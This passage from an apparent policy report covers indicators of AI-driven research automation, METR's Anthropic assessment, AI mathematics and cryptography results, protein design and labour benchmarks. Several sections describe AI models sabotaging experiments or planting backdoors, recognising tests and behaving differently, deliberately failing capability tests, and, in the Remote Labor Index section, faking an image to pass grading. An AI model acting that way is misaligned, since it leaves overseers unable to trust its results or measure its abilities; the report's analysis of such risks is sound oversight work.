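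How researchers spend their time is harder to measure but more informative for governments. Software would record researchers' screens and sort what they do into activities. If researchers spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI and reviewing its output, that would be strong evidence of automation. If AI's output kept growing while the time spent reviewing it fell, people would probably be losing track of the research. Staff may object to the software, and it can't measure how hard someone is thinking.

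The number of subversion incidents concerns safety more than speed. A company would count every case in which AI tried to sabotage an experiment, plant a backdoor or manipulate results during real work. An increase would mean that AI needs more supervision, even if every attempt failed. But the count would also rise if the company improved its monitoring, and fall if an AI learned to hide its attempts. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record how they detected each incident and how severe it was.

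Some of the metrics are most useful in combination. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions is not alarming by itself if AI is more reliable than people, but it is much more worrying if defects in AI-produced work are also rising.

The number of researchers a company employs is probably the least useful warning indicator. A fall would suggest automation, but researchers become more valuable while AI does everything except a few tasks that only they can do, so a company might keep hiring them until shortly before it stopped needing them.

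Chan and colleagues admit that many of the metrics lag, since they measure automation that has already happened. A small change in a metric can also correspond to a large effect. In Kwa's model of automated research, going from 98% to 99% of tasks automated doubles people's effective labour, just as going from zero to 50% does. The later doubling would barely show on a chart of the share of tasks automated.

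Companies could also report false figures, perhaps understating automation because they fear intervention. The paper recommends that outsiders corroborate the data and that governments collect the most sensitive items confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. These items would include the capital share, computing power use, subversion incidents and AI's role in major decisions. California's SB 27 would require some of this reporting.

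### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Better data may not settle the argument. In July 2025, CSET held a workshop for people from frontier companies, government, universities and non-profits. Participants agreed that companies already used their best AI models to build the next ones, and that an extremely rapid acceleration was possible. They disagreed widely about how likely it was, and often talked past each other because they had different views of how research works, four of which Toner and colleagues describe.

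| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, until people have no part in it | It keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | It levels off, because each improvement is harder to find than the last |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks, but never certain others | The tasks left to people limit its speed |
| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones appear that only people can do | It may be very fast, but people remain central |

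Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, a process becomes at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast if a fraction *f* of its work speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't speed up at all. Kwa uses the same expression. Someone who expects an explosion thinks *f* will keep rising towards 1, while someone who expects a bottleneck thinks it will stop, perhaps at 0.9. Both would expect research to go up to ten times as fast once AI did 90% of the tasks, so observing that speed would not show who was right.

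Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to go against it. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools and predict that models would catch up quickly once the tools improved. When AI automates another group of tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that AI has automated the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them.

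In a CSET report, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI climbs a ladder of research skills, from software and hardware engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and finally setting the direction of a whole research programme. The time AI takes to get from one rung to the next gives some indication of when it might reach the top. In January, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Kirgis and colleagues have since tested AI agents on open-ended research, and the agents did badly. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress on the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation.

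There might be a further delay between automated AI research and its effects on the rest of the world. An AI that was excellent at AI research might still need large amounts of data, or slow physical experiments, to become good at anything else. Workshop participants also disagreed about this. Measuring how efficiently models learn unfamiliar tasks would help estimate how long the delay might be.

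For now, most of the evidence inside companies becomes public only if they choose to release it. IFP wants companies to voluntarily disclose much more about automation. Some former officials at CSET's workshop also spoke well of informal sharing with government agencies, and the workshop report warns that strict legal duties could lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share. That risk is real, but informal sharing is least dependable when a company has something to hide.

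### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known public indicator. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when its input is zero, so the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, its time horizon. A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

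The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two horizons are not strictly comparable because METR added much longer tasks in the meantime.

The trend, if it continues, gives a rough idea of how much warning remains. A working month is about 170 hours, a little over six times the current horizon, so models would reach month-long tasks in roughly nine or ten months. They would reach three-month tasks about 15 months after the November update, in early 2028. CSET's report suggests that AI will need to do tasks of several months *reliably* before research becomes highly automated. These horizons assume only a 50% success rate, so that point would come later. It would come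 sooner if AI itself speeds up progress.

The main doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to research. Trial-and-reward training works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where a mistake might take months to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement that METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

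Time horizons work well as a public warning because they move early and METR can run the tests without relying on a company's own figures. But longer horizons are harder to measure, and the tests become most expensive at about the point when governments most need them. Timing a skilled person once on a three-month task costs three months' salary, and METR needs many tasks and several people to get a dependable result.

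### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so scores can keep rising after models have mastered older tests. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024.

In August 2026 Epoch saw no recent acceleration in the index. Companies were meanwhile reporting that AI had sped up their research considerably, and Anthropic's own data pointed to faster progress. Governments following only the public index would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

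### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to find out what was happening inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

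Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes the company's internal models.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
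|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range is wide partly because treating a rise from 150 to 160 on the index as the same amount of progress as a rise from 160 to 170 requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look bigger than it was.

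The finding is also narrower than some accounts suggest. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

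### Why the public index looked steady

The disagreement with Epoch may arise because the public index leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the speed of progress. Adding the newer internal models makes a lasting change look much more likely. Estimates of the acceleration rose accordingly, from at least 1.5 times in one set of Anthropic's model documentation to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 in METR's assessment.

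The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), gives a different explanation. The overall index had already begun rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, and its acceleration is visible in the ordinary public index if one looks at the company separately. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late. AI coding agents can't explain OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they weren't good enough then.

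This would explain why Epoch saw nothing unusual in August, because an index of the best model from any company changes little when one company catches up with another's pace. It would also mean that the data do not show AI speeding up its own development.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since February 2026 than before, which is evidence against catch-up as the whole explanation. Late adoption of reasoning training would not produce that change, because pretraining comes before reasoning training. OpenAI was also the first to adopt reasoning training.

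On November 9, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index, five points above the previous record, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. OpenAI's next model roughly matched the score the following week. Two models are not enough to establish a new trend, but a government relying on the public index would have seen the first hint of acceleration about a year after METR's data suggest the acceleration began at Anthropic.

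### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated, with uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

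If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI improves through more training compute, growing at a rate *g*<sub>c</sub>, and better software, growing at *g*<sub>s</sub>. If the total rate doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the increase:

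$$g_s' = 2(g_s + g_c) - g_c = 2g_s + g_c$$

If software and compute had been growing equally fast, software must now improve three times as fast as before. If software had been growing twice as fast as compute, it must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2–3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers do about ten times as much work in a day.

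In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. This is weak confirmation, because they voted with emoji and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both triple, progress also triples, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for growth in research compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

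METR's finding about *training* compute does not rule this out, because Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments. But if Anthropic bought that compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra progress. A policy of capping research compute would work better the more that compute contributes to progress.

### What Anthropic redacted and what it rounded down

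METR kept control of the conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR used its right to say when a redaction affected a finding, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

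According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and that finding bears directly on how much time is left. CSET's experts also disagreed most on this question. Outsiders now have a credible evaluator's answer to it but can't check the reasons. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them on commercial grounds.

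METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public version of Anthropic's risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate only slightly below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

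The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because a doubled rate of progress was the level set in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, but it left out the company's own doubt, which a government would most have needed to know about.

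An earlier review by METR (2026) found different problems in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and asked for indicators that would change earlier. METR received much better access in August, though Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

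### When models recognise that they are being tested

Chan and colleagues point out that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This undermines tests for misaligned behaviour most. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently when it is helping to train its successor, so the results could make AI research look safer to automate than it is.

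Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that a model could deliberately fail hard tasks to avoid restrictions. This would shorten its measured time horizon and delay the warning. Evaluators can reduce this risk by comparing test results with the model's performance in ordinary work. If it completes week-long projects for the company's engineers but fails day-long tasks in a test, the test is not a reliable measure of its ability.

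Some indicators come from a company's ordinary work rather than from tests, such as how fast its models improve, how it divides its computing power and what defects turn up in real code. An AI could still hide sabotage from the company's monitors, but a doubling in the speed of progress would be much harder to hide. As models get better at recognising tests, governments will need to rely more on this kind of evidence, and companies hold most of it.

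### How much warning each indicator gives

| Indicator | When it changes | When outsiders can see it | Likely warning before full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Well before automation | Soon after a model's release | About a year, if the trend holds |
| Epoch index | As progress accelerates | After several releases | Less than a year if acceleration continues |
| Pace inside a company | As progress accelerates | Months later, if the company allows it | About a year, less the delay |
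| Tests of open-ended research | Perhaps only near the end | After each round of tests | Possibly very little |
| Capital share and researchers' time | As automation happens | Only if the company reports them | Little without frequent reports |
| Headcount | Possibly after automation | Through public estimates | Possibly none |

These are rough judgements, and they assume that automation comes soon. The figure of about a year for a company's internal pace comes partly from extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much research its models do. In Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If a bottleneck appears, the same indicators would have given either several years' warning or a false alarm.

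Part of the delay is avoidable. Models that may have crossed Anthropic's threshold existed by July 15, but the public did not learn of METR's doubts until November 5, 16 weeks later. METR needed most of that time to gain access, hold interviews and agree on redactions. Embedded evaluators who already had the data could report to a government agency within days. The agency could also see the evidence that Anthropic kept from its competitors. Cutting the delay to two weeks would give governments about three more months to act, even if methods of measuring AI did not improve.

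## What the early automation of mathematics and other sciences has shown

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" from AI. He had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him and agreed, but warned that this could change quickly. Eight months later OpenAI published, in a single day, 722 mathematical manuscripts by one AI model.

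Universities, journals and standards bodies had not planned for the early automation of mathematics and other sciences. Mathematicians coped better than they might have because they already had software that checks proofs. A government plan to replace old encryption, drawn up for a different reason, helped cryptographers. Biologists have no quick equivalent of the proof-checking software or the encryption plan.

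### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts, which OpenAI posted on October 6, contain solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

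Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Three out of 722 is a low error rate, but it counts only errors found within a day. The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread when AI-written papers build on each other.

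About 45% of the 722 papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors, which leaves roughly 400 papers for people to check. If a specialist needed two weeks for each, those 400 would take about 17 years of full-time work, and all 722 would take about 30.

### What a proof checker does

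Lean, the software OpenAI used, requires the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If a single step fails, for example because of a sign error, Lean rejects the proof.

A referee normally has to follow the whole argument, which may run to a hundred pages. If the proof is written in Lean, the software checks the argument, and a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the paper claims. These may take up less than a page. It doesn't matter how long the proof is or whether anyone trusts the model that wrote it. Mathematicians could therefore accept hundreds of results in October without waiting for referees.

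Checking a proof in Lean can't show why the theorem is true, whether it matters, or whose earlier ideas the proof relies on. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that mathematicians advising OpenAI called its maths release "the beginning, not the completion".

Checking also fell behind as output grew. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that each of the ten results OpenAI published on August 1 had a manuscript, a walkthrough of the reasoning and a Lean certificate. Two months later, more than half of the papers had no checkable proof. Mathematics has the best checking tools of any field, so backlogs in other fields are likely to be much larger.

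### Careers and credit

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three MIT researchers, collected answers from 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions about how AI was affecting their plans. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

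People worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, so the share among all young mathematicians could be lower. But almost everyone answered before October 6, and the release that day probably didn't make them more optimistic. The survey measures expectations, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2024 chose the career when few people expected any of this, and will be looking for a job in 2029.

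Disputes about credit had also started before the October release. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported accusations that OpenAI had broken academic norms. The mathematician Fournier-Facio said OpenAI was now taking part in high-level research and should meet the same standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and already met the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper that week.

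Correctness was the easier part of that dispute because Lean can settle it. Deciding whether a paper gives earlier authors enough credit still requires people who know the literature.

### The factoring records

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a much larger number. Researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from a public list of challenges, and the record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude.

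The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, without needing new mathematics. Weis concluded that many organisations with large collections of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

The usual estimate for the work needed to factor a number *N* with the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, is roughly proportional to:

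$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, breaking an 896-bit key takes about seven times as much work as breaking an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one, which is within reach of a large data centre. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Better engineering and more chips can therefore break old, short keys, but breaking the keys that most RSA systems now use would require a mathematical shortcut or a large quantum computer.

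### The December warning

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies supported the call, and a cryptographer told Newsweek that such a warning was quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

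Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

Many people confused these secret findings with research Anthropic published on November 30. That work does concern the new standards, two of which, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about high-dimensional grids called lattices. Anthropic's models found a quantum attack whose advantage grows as one dimension of the problem gets larger. The standards fix that dimension at 256 and gain strength in another way, so the attack is useless against them at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of experts, estimated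 that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, would be far fewer than the attack needs. Even so, Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### How an existing plan shortens the response

The government could react within months of the discoveries because it was already preparing for quantum computers. In June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which set most of the dates below.

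| Step | Where it stood when the warning came |
|---|---|
| Choose replacement algorithms | NIST had published the first final standards in 2024 |
| Put someone in charge at each agency | Due in July 2026 |
| Tell agencies to review their most important systems and plan the change | Guidance due in September 2026 |
| Try out the migration on some of NIST's own systems | Due to start by December 2026 and finish by the end of 2027 |
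| Buy only quantum-resistant products for new national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Replace the way the most important civilian systems agree on keys | Due by the end of 2030 |
| Replace digital signatures on the same systems | Due by the end of 2031 |
| Stop allowing the old algorithms under NIST standards | After 2035 |

NIST had taken about eight years to choose the replacements, finishing in 2024. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had also set out which existing standards were vulnerable and what should replace them. By December the main remaining job was to install the replacements faster. NIST (2026) told organisations to do this "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems, and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations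 forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The government had done the slow, fairly cheap work early, following the staged approach that suits measures with long lead times. But it was also lucky that a plan made for quantum computers happened to suit an AI discovery, which it did because the new standards use different mathematics. If AI had found a practical attack on lattices instead, the same plan would have moved everyone to algorithms that were vulnerable to it.

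CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends that NIST standardise more algorithms based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It also recommends that organisations combine schemes and design systems in which they can quickly replace a scheme. This last practice, called cryptographic agility, would help against discoveries that nobody has predicted.

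Even with a good plan, some equipment can't be upgraded because its encryption is built in for life, so the owner has to replace the whole device. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), and upgrading in 2027 won't protect anything they copied before then.

### Who should hear about a dangerous result

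Anthropic showed the lattice results to several members of CIRG on November 16 and published them two weeks later, on the same day as the group's assessment that they posed no practical danger. It shared its other, more serious findings privately with the government.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how poorly the private route informed everyone else. NIST named no algorithms, and Soghoian understands that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. The public had only fragments, such as a report that a reliable source had told the security expert Bruce Schneier of a break in P-256, a method used across much of the internet. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems, whereas preparations for the year 2000 software bug included years of planning and testing.

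There was a good reason for some of the secrecy, since naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third group could probably do so too. Secrecy is most useful for giving people time to upgrade, and they upgrade faster if they know what to replace first. The government could at least publish a list of which types of system to replace first, without describing the attack.

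The NSA is also an awkward choice to control what the public hears, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the agency might require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and a first look at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A long pause would leave defenders knowing less, while foreign researchers and criminals could continue the work.

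The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. The June order also proposes that federal contractors accept reports of cryptographic vulnerabilities. Its examples, missing encryption and unapproved algorithms, are mistakes in particular systems, and a flaw in mathematics that everyone relies on needs a different reporting channel.

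### Protein design and its safeguards

In November OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which researchers usually do with specialised biology models. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

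An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs. If each had an independent 11% chance of working, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance (1 − 0.89<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one that worked. The real chance depends on the target, and similar designs may fail together. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also reach the right tissue, have the intended effect and be safe.

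The same skills could help someone design a harmful protein. That person would still need to have the DNA made, which is why biosecurity experts pay close attention to suppliers. Frontier developers already filter requests about biological weapons, and many DNA suppliers voluntarily screen customers and orders. A 2024 federal framework was meant to require researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

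A general legal duty to screen was still a proposal in August 2026, as was the extra funding that Fist and colleagues wanted for pathogen monitoring and protective equipment. Under a voluntary system, a malicious customer can look for a supplier that doesn't take part.

AI design may also make screening harder. Screening usually compares an order with known dangerous sequences, but a newly designed protein might do the same thing as a known toxin while having a quite different sequence. A law should therefore require screening but let an agency update the tests, as with the thresholds for frontier AI.

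### Which fields lack a proof checker

The main difference between fields is how quickly someone who distrusts an AI result can check it. The times below are rough.

| Result | How to check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of an RSA number | Multiply them together | Less than a second |
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Run Lean and read the formal statement | Often minutes of computing, plus the reading |
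| A theorem without one | Ask referees to read the proof | Weeks to years |
| An attack on encryption that is too big to run | Ask experts to estimate its cost | About two weeks for CIRG's first assessment |
| A protein that binds its target | Make it and test it | Days to weeks |
| A medicine that works | Run clinical trials | Years |
| An open-ended idea in AI research | Run experiments and ask experts whether the idea matters | No fixed time |

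Most of biology, medicine and the social sciences have no equivalent of Lean because their claims are about the world, and a computer can't test them by logic alone. The same is true of part of AI research. These fields can automate some checking, for example with robotic laboratories, but they will still have to choose which results to test. Large numbers of plausible papers could waste far more of a biologist's time than a mathematician's.

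### Responses worth preparing

NIST could run a disclosure channel for cryptography, with a standing group of outside experts, like CIRG, on which the NSA would have a seat but no veto. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Replacing an algorithm across the internet takes far longer, so the group would have to set each publication date case by case and publish its reasons afterwards. Health agencies could set up a similar channel for biology before a company has something urgent to report.

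CIRG also asks AI companies to reveal which encryption systems their models failed to break and how hard they tried. Cryptographers trust a system more when it survives serious attacks, and only the companies know which attacks their unreleased models have attempted.

AI companies could supply checkable proofs with the mathematics they publish, as OpenAI did in August, and journals could give those papers priority. The companies have the models and computing power to do this. Public research funders could pay for Lean's shared library of definitions, which benefits everyone but earns nobody much money. In biology, the same funders could pay independent laboratories to repeat a sample of AI results.

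Universities and funders could extend the contracts of early-career researchers whose projects AI has suddenly completed, and pay some of them to check and explain the backlog of results. For example, 200 two-year posts at $100,000 a year would cost $40 million. AI can already write formal proofs, so jobs translating proofs into Lean may not last long. The case is stronger for paying people to judge whether a formal statement is the right one, explain results and connect them with the rest of the subject. If a funder waits several years to see what happens, many of the people it wanted to keep may have left.

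Journals and mathematical societies could set rules on credit fairly quickly, since they already have rules for human authors. A reasonable rule would require a company to name the model, describe what people contributed, search for earlier work and correct missing citations. Researchers have criticised OpenAI for keeping its mathematics model closed. In mathematics, this mainly affects who can do the next piece of research, because anyone can check a Lean proof without the model. In experimental sciences, reviewers may also need the data and the failed designs, since a company that reported only its successes could make an 11% hit rate look like 100%.

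## How to detect and respond to broad automation of work

Broad task automation will probably have no clear starting date, unlike OpenAI's mathematical results, which the company released in a single day. Companies hand paid work to AI one task at a time, and many will hire fewer people instead of dismissing anyone. Governments have to detect the change by combining tests of what AI can do, records of how people use it, and figures on hiring, wages and unemployment. Test scores are likely to change first and the unemployment rate last.

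### Tests on real paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can do freelance work that somebody has already paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent passes.

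The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the top rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects, or 14.6% if the other 22 count as failures.

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Early agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that they had only one hour. Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, along with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its drafts. Two scores are also too few to establish a trend. AI would pass half the projects in spring 2028 if the rate kept rising in a straight line,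 or in about February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as many benchmark scores do. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the true rate is probably already higher.

AI also has to be cheap enough to replace the freelancer. If every attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in attempts, well above the average price of $633, and someone would still have to check which attempts worked. A client who knew in advance which projects suit AI would pay far less.

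Human grading makes the index slow and expensive to update. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which ranked the newest models in roughly the right order but passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the crude underlying 3D model.

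Scores depend heavily on which work a test includes. Brand and Burnham compared three tests in February 2026.

| Test | Work covered | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Digital tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

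In the same month, AI looked almost useless on one test and close to professional standard on another. Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores on all three tests would change how people do their jobs without replacing those people, because each test provides a complete, self-contained task. A large part of most jobs is working out what somebody wants.

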